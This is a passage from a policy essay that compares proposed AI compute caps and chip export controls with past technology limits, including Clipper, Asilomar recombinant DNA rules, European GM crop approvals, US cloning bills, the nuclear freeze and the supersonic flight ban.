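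The end of the computer limits fits the prediction that controls are harder to keep once many companies and users depend on a technology, but the Clipper chip fits it less well. In 1994, NIST said that most Americans had minimal privacy protection on their telephones, which means few people depended on encrypted calls. Companies fought the chip largely to protect a market they expected to have. Early controls may therefore still face organized opposition if an industry can foresee the profits it would lose.

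### Do AI chip limits age the same way?

Modern export controls also use performance limits, and a consumer product has already exceeded one. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that the October 2023 rules restricted sales to China of the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells to gamers. In the 1990s, the US government usually raised the limit when consumer products reached it. This time it kept the restriction because it wanted to hold China back, not just to regulate the rarest machines.

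Buyers can also get around the controls by combining weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls assume restricted buyers can't do this but include no way to prevent it. *Whack-a-Chip* concludes that broader hardware limits will mostly lead Chinese developers to use the next chip below the threshold. One proposal is to limit the speed of connections between chips so that owners can't build them into a large training cluster. Officials considered similar restrictions on networking equipment around 2000, but critics objected that foreign companies already sold it cheaply.

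In 1995 the government commissioned a Stanford University study that made a more systematic comparison. It listed six factors that determine whether officials can control a computer. GAO criticized the study for giving little evidence that computers had become uncontrollable, but the factors are useful.

| Factor | Computers in the 1990s | AI data-center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Ordinary business machines soon reached the limits | Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips |
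| Ease of upgrading | Owners could add processors without the maker's knowledge | Owners can add chips but need fast connections between them |
| Physical size | Machines kept getting smaller | Smugglers have needed forklifts to move servers |
| Number sold | Hard to track beyond a point between 200 and several thousand | More than 20 million worldwide |
| Sales channels | Makers and resellers | Chipmakers, server companies and cloud providers |
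| Entry price | Falling | Billions of dollars for a large facility, though customers can rent chips |

AI chips look harder to control than supercomputers since so many are sold, but small leaks are less serious because a developer needs many chips. One diverted supercomputer could be useful to a weapons laboratory. The 74 servers smuggled in the Taiwanese case would hold 592 chips if each contained eight. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, those chips would need about 16 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with two weeks for the 20,000-chip cluster. The estimated leak of 140,000 chips in 2024 is more serious, because it would be enough for seven such clusters if the buyers could bring the chips together.

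The supply chain for AI chips is also easier to control at its source. Companies in several countries could assemble a fast computer from mass-produced processors, whereas most advanced AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML. The few governments involved could agree on rules that apply before a chip leaves the factory. This advantage shrinks as Huawei produces more chips, just as Japanese competition limited what the United States could achieve alone in the 1990s.

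The encryption export rules are a closer precedent for controls on AI models than for limits on hardware, because software can be copied and sent abroad without a shipment for customs to stop. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the AI Diffusion Rule was the first to put the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models under export control. After the government rescinded that rule, it used its remaining legal powers to require a licence before Anthropic transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Chips are easier to stop at a border, so the failure of encryption controls is weaker evidence against limits on hardware.

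### Would foreign buyers trust the chips?

In 2000, GAO asked government officials and industry representatives about attaching monitoring devices to exported computers, and heard three objections that opponents of the Chip Security Act now repeat. Foreign customers might avoid American products for fear of surveillance, owners might tamper with the devices, and officials still wouldn't know what the computers were doing.

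A location check is less intrusive than the Clipper chip was. The government doesn't hold a key to the customer's data, and the check can't switch the chip off. Engineers could also publish the method for anyone to inspect, which Clipper's designers refused to do. These differences address much of the security objection, but a foreign buyer may still dislike reporting to an American company or agency.

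Because a location check does not disable the chip, an owner who blocks the signal can keep using it, much as Clipper users could escape surveillance and keep their encryption. But the exporter would notice that the chip had stopped replying and could refuse further sales, whereas police might not have discovered an evasive Clipper user until they tried to listen in.

Stronger controls would resemble Clipper more closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes chips that slow down or stop working without continuing approval. Other chips would sit in a sealed enclosure with a trusted processor and destroy themselves if tampered with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that each country would have to trust that nobody had built a secret way to extract the chip's key. A global compute cap might need such hardware,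 and China would have more reason to distrust it than foreign telephone buyers had to distrust Clipper.

The alliance against such hardware might also be smaller than the one against Clipper. Encryption could protect anyone with a telephone, but few households own a data-center chip. Six companies have also endorsed the Chip Security Act. Civil libertarians could attract more support if the controls reached personal computers, as controls on sales to China already do for one gaming card.

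A more immediate risk for supporters is that officials will weaken a law while it remains in force. Like the 1998 act, the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act lets the executive branch relax the rules if it gives Congress notice and a justification. Under the 1998 act, presidents sent Congress reports that GAO repeatedly found inadequate, but the higher limits took effect anyway.

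## Earlier limits on genetic engineering, modified crops and cloning

Biologists, European governments and US legislators have all sought preemptive limits on biotechnology. In 1974, a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain genetic experiments, although none had harmed anyone. Scientists and officials relaxed this limit within a decade. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 and later turned that pause into strict, lasting rules. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw human cloning, but the ban never became law.

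### Recombinant DNA and the scientists' own pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, they learned to insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the dispute to 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Another biologist called him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. There was little evidence of danger at the time. SV40 had contaminated some early polio vaccine, but the available data on several million recipients didn't suggest any change in cancer rates.

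In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. The pause drew protests, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

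About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Invited lawyers warned them about liability for accidents, which made them more determined to agree on their own rules. Fredrickson reports that only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium.

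Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, replaced the pause with four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
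| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | Work that could create an organism able to cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Scientists were to keep deferring work with highly dangerous germs or toxin genes, and any culture of more than 10 liters that could make a harmful product. The most original safeguard was the use of weakened bacteria, which protected people even if a technician made a mistake, because any that escaped would probably die.

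A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, which ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Researchers who ignored the guidelines could lose their federal grants, but companies that took no federal money did not have to follow them.

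### Cambridge's citizens review the experts

The scientists had formed a narrow alliance. The conference invited no organizations as such. Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars have long criticized the conference as insular. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the participants in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own.

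A broader alliance formed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how biologists who opposed the laboratory found an ally in the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a populist who regularly picked fights with Harvard. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow toward a daycare center. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Vellucci said "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

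Supporters of the research replied that the NIH guidelines made it safe. *A Controversy On Tape* reports that Watson and Berg wrote to Vellucci because they feared he would ban the work completely. On 7 July 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA research, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, limits it to work requiring P3 or P4 laboratories. Time also describes a pause on P3 research, so the narrower version is more likely. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. When Vellucci asked for 90 more days, the council agreed to only 30, as Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually*.

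The council also asked for a review board. In a letter to the council, the City of Cambridge's manager (1976) explained that he had not appointed experts because the scientists disagreed among themselves and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He chose residents instead, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a hospital secretary, a physician and a former mayor. They questioned experts on both sides for about five months, then recommended that the research go ahead under additional conditions.

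The council adopted those conditions 9–0 on 7 February 1977. The roll call in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) shows no votes against and no absences, although Time reported that the council "overrode" Vellucci. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It prohibited work that needed a P4 laboratory and required P3 laboratories to use weakened bacteria. Institutions had to check whether those bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory.

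### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy's 1977 bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a critical article in *Reason*. A House alternative would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to private companies for two years, as Zimmerman explained for the subcommittee in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 bills between the release of the NIH guidelines and the end of 1978, all introduced by Democrats, and none became law.

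The scientists' alliance had changed sides by late 1977. Laboratories had carried out more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm, and several people who had first raised the alarm thought they had exaggerated the danger. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that they were lobbying against the strictest provisions of Kennedy's bill. They also feared that a federal law would let states and towns impose harsher limits.

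Harvard wanted federal rules to override local ones. It supported one House bill with strong language on federal standards, then withdrew its support after an amendment weakened that language, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Some AI companies have taken a similar position on state AI laws. A company or university may accept national regulation mainly because it would replace stricter rules, and stop supporting it if it wouldn't.

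Spivak and colleagues suggest another reason the bills failed. In 1978, scientists used the technique to make human insulin, so legislators could weigh a visible medical benefit against a danger that no one had observed. The evidence doesn't show how much this contributed to the bills' failure and how much the lobbying did.

### Whether the fear was mistaken

The NIH made no substantial changes to its rules until the end of 1978, then relaxed them quickly. By about 1982, it had delegated most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the rules delayed research by two or three years at most. Both men had a stake in that judgment, since Fredrickson directed the NIH during the dispute and Walters served on its advisory committee.

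No one has shown that recombinant DNA research caused the epidemics or cancers that people feared. The precautions may have worked, or there may have been little to prevent. A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether the years without harm came under strict or loose rules. Suppose a scientist in 1974 thought there was a 10% chance that the experiments were dangerous. If they were, the chance of visible harm over several years would be 20% under strict rules and 80% under loose ones.

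- Several harmless years under strict rules would fit a dangerous technique with probability 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and a safe one with probability 0.90. The estimated chance of danger would fall only to 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8%.
- Several more harmless years under loose rules would reduce the first figure to 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016. The estimate would then be 0.016 ÷ 0.916, or less than 2%.

The years after 1982 are therefore better evidence than the years before. Laboratories made millions of recombinant molecules under looser rules, and no one demonstrated any harm. Direct tests also suggested that the risk was low. By 1977, specialists had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, so the specific fear of 1974 was probably mistaken.

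The decision to pause may still have been reasonable, because nobody had this evidence in 1974. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* recounts that when Berg was asked in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". By Sunstein's reasoning, the delay also counts as a risk, since patients may have waited longer for insulin and other drugs. Fredrickson adds that the rules hampered the research that could have measured the danger.

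Walters criticizes the 1976 guidelines more for lacking a clear revision procedure than for being strict. Without one, scientists who proposed changes could seem to be breaking the rules. The Asilomar statement had called for regular reassessment, but nobody had settled who would decide on revisions or on what evidence. A compute threshold with a fixed review date would avoid part of this problem.

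Cambridge's rules outlasted the public's fear, and companies came to value them. When Biogen, a new biotechnology company, was looking for a site in 1980, it found that the city had accidentally repealed its 1977 ordinance. Biogen helped revive and revise the rules because it wanted a clear permit more than a lenient one. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on neighboring Somerville, where there was no ordinance and frightened residents wanted a ban. It moved to Cambridge in 1982, and Vellucci privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company there. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires compliance with the NIH guidelines.

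Scheffler argues that stable rules helped the local industry, which became the densest biotechnology cluster in the world. The two companies' choices show that strict local rules, once settled, don't necessarily drive an industry away. But the rules may not have attracted the companies, since both also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

### Modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to let a plant survive weedkiller or produce its own insecticide. By 1998, the European Union had approved several, and no one had shown that any had harmed a consumer. Two studies then caused alarm. In August 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats, but the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged his study flawed. The following year, a laboratory experiment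 found that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch caterpillars. Researchers later concluded from field studies that caterpillars in the wild met too little of the pollen for it to do much harm.

Europeans had another reason to doubt official assurances about modified crops. In March 1996, British ministers admitted that BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle, had probably infected people who ate beef. The government had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. The first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe later that year, and campaigners could cite BSE as a reason to distrust regulators.

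The BSE scare probably strengthened distrust of modified food, but it doesn't explain all of the opposition. In 1997, more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against modified food and crops, although Austria had not yet found a case of BSE in its own cattle.

The alliance against the crops included groups with different aims:

- Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth feared that modified plants would spread or harm wildlife.
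- Consumer groups wanted labels so that shoppers could choose.
- The French small farmers' union Confédération Paysanne did not want farmers to depend on a few seed companies.
- Organic growers could lose sales if modified pollen reached their fields.

British supermarkets also removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, starting with the chain Iceland in 1998. In Yandle's terms, the organic growers and some retailers were potential bootleggers, since they could profit from selling food without modified ingredients.

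The EU stopped approving new modified crops after October 1998, though no law required it to. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. Together they held 30 of the EU ministers' 87 weighted votes, and 26 were enough to deny a proposal the required majority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops after a deadlock, but chose not to.

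In Europe, companies needed permission before they could sell a modified crop, so governments could stop sales by doing nothing. This gave supporters of the limit an advantage that American supporters of a compute cap don't have, because an American developer can train a larger model unless someone passes a law against it.

The US government and seed companies said the halt was protectionist and had no scientific basis. In May 2003, President George W. Bush also argued that Europe's restrictions discouraged African countries from planting crops that could reduce hunger. That month, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

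The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" in approving individual products. It also ruled against bans by six EU countries because the bans were not based on adequate risk assessments. The EU's scientific committees had already assessed the banned crops, so the countries couldn't rely on the rule that allows provisional measures when evidence is insufficient. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or object to requiring approval before sale. Its ruling made an indefinite, informal pause harder to defend but left room for precautionary measures that had a procedure and a deadline.

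The halt had ended by then. New EU laws required companies to trace modified ingredients and to label food if modified material made up more than 0.9% of any ingredient. In May 2004, after ministers had deadlocked again, the Commission approved imports of a modified sweet corn. Europe now imports large amounts of modified soy for animal feed, but the only modified crop its farmers grow is an insect-resistant maize, approved in 1998 and planted mostly in Spain. A 2015 law lets governments ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without new evidence of danger. Seventeen countries and several regions used it.

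The scientific evidence has been more favorable to modified crops than European policy has. In 2016, the US National Academies found no sound evidence that food from modified crops was riskier to eat than other food. They also found that heavy use of weedkiller on crops modified to resist it had produced resistant weeds, a serious problem for farmers. Some agricultural concerns were therefore better founded than the health fears that had attracted the most attention.

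Gene editing, a newer technique that can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species, has divided farmers. In 2018, in a case brought by Confédération Paysanne, the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing law on modified organisms. Europe's largest farm lobby, Copa-Cogeca, wanted looser rules, but organic growers did not. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed to exempt edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or to produce known insecticides would not be exempt. Seeds of exempt plants would carry a label, but food made from them would not. The agreement then needed formal approval from the Parliament and the national governments.

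### Human cloning in the United States

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nobody had cloned a human, but the results in animals were strong evidence that trying would be dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals died before or soon after birth. Almost everyone in Congress opposed using the method to make a baby.

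They disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research. The method that could produce a cloned child also lets scientists make an embryo, extract stem cells from it for research and never place it in a womb. A total ban would forbid both uses, while a narrow ban would forbid only the birth of a cloned child.

The Catholic bishops and the National Right to Life Committee wanted a total ban on cloning because research cloning destroys embryos. Some feminists and environmentalists also wanted to stop research cloning, at least temporarily, for other reasons. Judy Norsigian, a coauthor of the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, told Congress that researchers would need many eggs and that extracting them could harm the women who provided them. Friends of the Earth worried that cloning could lead to genetically designed children. These feminist and environmental groups supported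 abortion rights or took no position on them, so they shared little with the bishops and the Committee beyond opposition to cloning.

Patient groups, universities and biotechnology companies accepted a ban on cloning babies but presented a ban on all human cloning, including for research, as a threat to cures. The actor Christopher Reeve, who had been paralyzed in a riding accident, spoke in the Senate in favor of research cloning. Supporters called this "therapeutic cloning", although no therapy existed yet. Opponents called the narrower ban "clone and kill" because scientists could create cloned embryos but would have to destroy them.

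| Date | Chamber | Question | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Senate | End debate on taking up a broad ban (60 votes needed) | 42–54 |
| July 2001 | House | Replace the total ban with a narrow one | 178–249 |
| July 2001 | House | Pass the total ban | 265–162 |
| February 2003 | House | Replace the total ban with a narrow one | 174–231 |
| February 2003 | House | Pass the total ban | 241–155 |
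| June 2007 | House | Pass a narrow ban (two-thirds needed) | 204–213 |

The 2001 bill would have made cloning a human embryo punishable by up to ten years in prison. President Bush supported it. In the Senate, Republican Sam Brownback and Democrat Mary Landrieu sponsored a total ban, while Republican Orrin Hatch, an opponent of abortion, and Democrat Dianne Feinstein sponsored a narrow one. Neither side could get 60 votes, and the Senate did not vote on either bill.

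For example, if 45 senators supported only a total ban, 45 supported only a narrow one and 10 opposed both, 90 would want to prohibit cloned babies, but each bill would fall 15 votes short of the 60 it needed. This kind of split occurred in the 2007 vote, when many opponents of cloning voted against the narrow ban because they thought it would make research cloning acceptable.

Bush's bioethics council looked for a compromise in 2002. Ten of its 17 voting members recommended a permanent ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. The other seven wanted the research to proceed under regulation. Congress adopted neither proposal.

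Countries at the United Nations had the same dispute. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, but the United States and others insisted that it also cover cloning for research. In 2003, a UN committee voted 80–79 to postpone the question for two years. In 2005, the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Some American states have banned cloning, but Congress has passed no general federal ban.

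A narrower measure on a related subject succeeded a decade later. Spivak and colleagues describe how Congress used a spending law in December 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to alter human embryos in heritable ways. Congress renewed the restriction the next year. Like the sponsors of the chip bills, its supporters attached it to legislation a president could hardly refuse to sign. They also restricted what an agency could approve, so they didn't need Congress to agree on a criminal ban.

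### Pauses, trust and the scope of a ban

The 1974 pause depended on unusual conditions. A few laboratories did the work, their scientists knew one another and relied on public grants, and nobody yet sold a product made with the technique. The signers also promised to stop their own experiments, whereas the AI employees' letter of July 2026 asked the government to prepare ways to slow development. A voluntary pause in AI would be harder to sustain because leading companies have large revenues to lose and can't count on rivals to wait.

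Scientists who admit uncertainty also take a political risk. Time reported that after Asilomar, newspapers that had ignored the research ran frightening headlines. Politicians proposed stricter controls than the scientists had wanted. An AI company that pauses training may worry about giving legislators a reason to impose a longer pause. Yet the Asilomar scientists avoided a federal law, and Walters thinks their openness increased public confidence.

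Cambridge let residents question both sides before the research went ahead, and by 1982 nobody came to the hearings to object to Biogen's expansion. European governments tightened their rules after public trust had collapsed, and most still keep modified crops out of their fields. Two cases can't prove that the timing explains the different outcomes. Cambridge also gained jobs and tax revenue from its laboratories, while European shoppers saw little benefit in a soybean that tolerates weedkiller.

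The European alliance held together during the halt partly because governments didn't have to say what would make the crops acceptable. Consumer groups could hope for labels while Greenpeace hoped for a permanent ban. The American alliance against cloning had to define a crime, which forced Congress to choose between a total and a narrow ban. Supporters of a compute cap would similarly have to choose whether to exempt medical research, military systems and models already in use. A temporary halt could postpone that choice, but the allies would still want different conditions for ending it.

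## Earlier campaigns on nuclear weapons, supersonic aircraft and weather modification

In 1982, Americans in nine states voted for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The campaign won local ballots much as opponents of data centers did in 2026, but the Senate refused to endorse a freeze. Opponents of supersonic airliners had a smaller movement, yet Congress stopped the American program in 1971, and the ban on supersonic flights over land that followed has lasted more than half a century. A newer campaign, from the political right, has led three states since 2024 to outlaw attempts to change the weather or reflect sunlight, although hardly anyone there was attempting either.

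### Votes for a nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, wrote the campaign's founding text in 1980. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Each country could check that the other had stopped, and both would keep the weapons they had. Because the proposal bound the Soviet Union from the start, people who distrusted Moscow could support it. The proposal resembles a worldwide compute cap that leaves existing models in use.

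Wisconsin was the first state to vote, in September 1982. According to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*, 76% of voters wanted the government to "work vigorously" for a mutual moratorium on nuclear weapons and their reduction. In November, the freeze won in eight more states, the District of Columbia, and 29 cities and counties, by an average of 60% to 40% (Jagoda, 1982, *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*). The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* lists Philadelphia, Miami's county, Montana and North Dakota among the places that approved it. Two rural counties in Arkansas rejected it.

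| State | Date in 1982 | In favor | What the measure supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 14 September | 75.8% | Negotiating a mutual moratorium and reduction, with verification |
| Massachusetts | 2 November | About 74% | A mutual freeze |
| New Jersey | 2 November | 66.0% | A mutual freeze, with the savings going to human needs and tax cuts |
| Rhode Island | 2 November | 58.7% | An immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze |
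| California | 2 November | 52.3% | A letter from the governor urging a verifiable freeze |
| Arizona | 2 November | 45.1% | A letter from the governor, and an annual "Peace Sunday" |

Michigan, Montana, North Dakota and Oregon also approved the freeze. Voters in Wisconsin, New Jersey, Rhode Island, California and Arizona alone cast about 11 million votes on it, more than 40 times as many as More Perfect Union counted on the data center measures of November 2026.

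Ballot wording may explain some of the differences between states. New Jersey's question, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, offered voters tax relief as well as arms control. Arizona's ballot title, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*, mentioned a "specified communication" and Peace Sunday but not nuclear weapons. Arizona was also more conservative than New Jersey, so we can't tell from the result how much the title mattered.

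Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), an activist's retrospective, reports that nearly a million people marched for the movement in New York in June 1982 and that several national polls found more than 70% support for it. But the ballot measures only advised the federal government, so voters could approve them without closing a local weapons factory or paying higher taxes. A town that bans data centers, by contrast, gives up a project.

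### From the ballot to Congress

In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 and adopted an alternative that President Reagan preferred. The November elections improved the freeze's chances. The Christian Science Monitor cites a CBS poll in which 55% of new House members favored it, compared with 49% of incumbents. On 4 May 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

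By then, members had amended the resolution so that the freeze would end unless arms reductions followed within a specified period, which made it easier for skeptics to vote for. Later that month, the House voted to release money for testing the MX, a new nuclear missile of the kind the freeze was meant to stop. In October, the Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40.

Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze. Reagan opposed it and carried 49 states. Many people who told pollsters they wanted a freeze must have voted for Reagan, probably because they cared more about the economy or trusted him more on defense. This fits the prediction that early limits do better in polls than in elections. Polls on AI limits may be an even weaker guide to how people will vote, because a compute cap is far less well known now than the freeze was in 1984.

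### What Reagan offered instead

The Reagan administration argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and Europe was its best example. By 1983 the Soviet Union had deployed more than 300 SS-20 missiles, each with three warheads, which could reach Western Europe or Asia. NATO planned to answer with 572 single-warhead missiles, but the first would not arrive until the end of the year. A freeze that spring would have left more than 900 Soviet warheads in place and canceled all 572 of NATO's.

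Supporters of the freeze replied that the United States was ahead in other categories, such as warheads on submarines, and that each country could already destroy the other. Reagan's officials also objected that the Soviets would have no reason to give up missiles if America had already agreed to build no more, and that nobody could verify a halt in production. Freeze supporters thought a complete halt would be easier to check than a numerical limit, since any new missile would be a violation. That was true of tests and launch sites, which satellites could see, but not of warheads made inside a factory. Inspectors of a compute cap would have the same difficulty inside a data center.

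Opponents of compute limits usually warn that the limits would bind the United States but not China. The dispute over the nuclear freeze shows that binding both sides doesn't end the argument, because a mutual halt favors whoever is ahead when it begins. The United States leads in AI chips, so Chinese officials would have the stronger reason to say that a freeze locks in their rival's lead.

In March 1983, six weeks before the House vote, Reagan proposed a defense against missiles that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The journalist Frances FitzGerald has argued that he meant it partly as an answer to the freeze movement. The technology didn't exist, but the proposal let Reagan offer frightened voters a way out of the arms race without concessions to Moscow. Opponents of a ban on more powerful AI could similarly offer guardrails, which most voters in the AI Policy Institute's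 poll preferred to a ban.

### Whether the campaign led to arms control

In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including the SS-20s and the missiles NATO had deployed in response. Historians disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, argues that protest in America and Europe pushed a reluctant Reagan administration into negotiations. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also finds that public pressure helped bring the United States into talks in the early 1980s. Paul Lettow emphasizes Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which long predated the campaign. Other writers give most of the credit to Reagan's military buildup or to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985,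 after the movement had peaked.

The sociologist David Meyer is more critical of how the campaign ended. He argues that politicians absorbed it by adopting its language while weakening its demand. The House's vote for the MX missile supports his argument.

The dates support a limited claim for the movement's influence. Talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982, while the campaign was growing and before most of the ballot votes, so protest could have affected when the talks began. The treaty came five years later and depended on a Soviet leader willing to accept inspections and give up more missiles than NATO did. Reagan's supporters also have a good argument in the treaty, since a freeze in 1983 would have left the SS-20s in place. Wittner could answer that Reagan might not have negotiated at all without the protests, though nobody can test that claim.

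### The airliner that Congress stopped funding

In 1963, President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. A supersonic aircraft drags a cone of compressed air behind it, and people on the ground hear a loud crack, called a sonic boom, as the cone passes over them. The boom hits a strip of land along the whole route, which one opponent of the SST estimated to be 40 to 60 miles wide.

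Before any airline flew supersonic aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how people would react to sonic booms. For six months in 1964, military jets produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the FAA received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 damage claims. In a survey of residents, the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73% during the trial, and the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%. The agency cited the 73% as good news, but opponents could cite the same survey as evidence that people were not getting used to the noise.

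The trial avoided part of Collingridge's dilemma because it showed people the harm while the industry was still small. Few of the dangers that worry AI researchers can be demonstrated to a whole city without causing unacceptable damage.

The Harvard physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. It had only about 230 members by June. Environmental groups joined the campaign, as did economists who doubted that the supersonic aircraft would pay for itself. Critics included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who disagreed about most economic policy, and the National Taxpayers Union worked alongside the Sierra Club. In the Senate, the Wisconsin Democrat William Proxmire attacked the project as a waste of public money. President Nixon, the aerospace unions and Boeing, which had won the contract, defended it.

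In March 1971, the Senate voted 51–46 against further funding for the supersonic transport, and the House also voted to end it. The allies didn't have to agree on whether noise or spending was the bigger problem, because one vote dealt with both. Because the government was paying most of the development costs, Congress could end the project by cutting off the money, without banning anything. AI companies mostly build with private capital, so supporters of a compute cap have no equivalent appropriation to defeat. Subsidies such as Texas's tax exemption for data centers come closest.

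### A ban that outlasted the fight

Two years later, the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the ban was meant to protect people from sonic booms, not to limit speed itself. Researchers could not say how loud a boom people would accept, so the FAA used the speed of sound as the limit. The agency also noted in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

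Few American companies lost much when the ban began, because Boeing's program had already ended. The main losers were the British and French makers of Concorde, which entered service in 1976 and flew mostly over oceans. The FAA considered new noise standards for supersonic aircraft in 1986 and proposed some in 1990, then withdrew the proposal in 1994 for lack of research.

Interest returned when new companies began designing supersonic aircraft. In 2018, Congress told the FAA to modernize its policies. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban, arguing that the ban held back American companies and that quieter technology had made it unnecessary (Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight*). The FAA missed the order's December 2025 deadline and published its proposal in July 2026 (The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic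 Overland Flight*, 2026). The House had passed a bill with the same aim in March, and the agency expected to finish its rules by mid-2027 (Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land*, 2026). Until then, only research and test flights can get special permission (DLA Piper, 2026).

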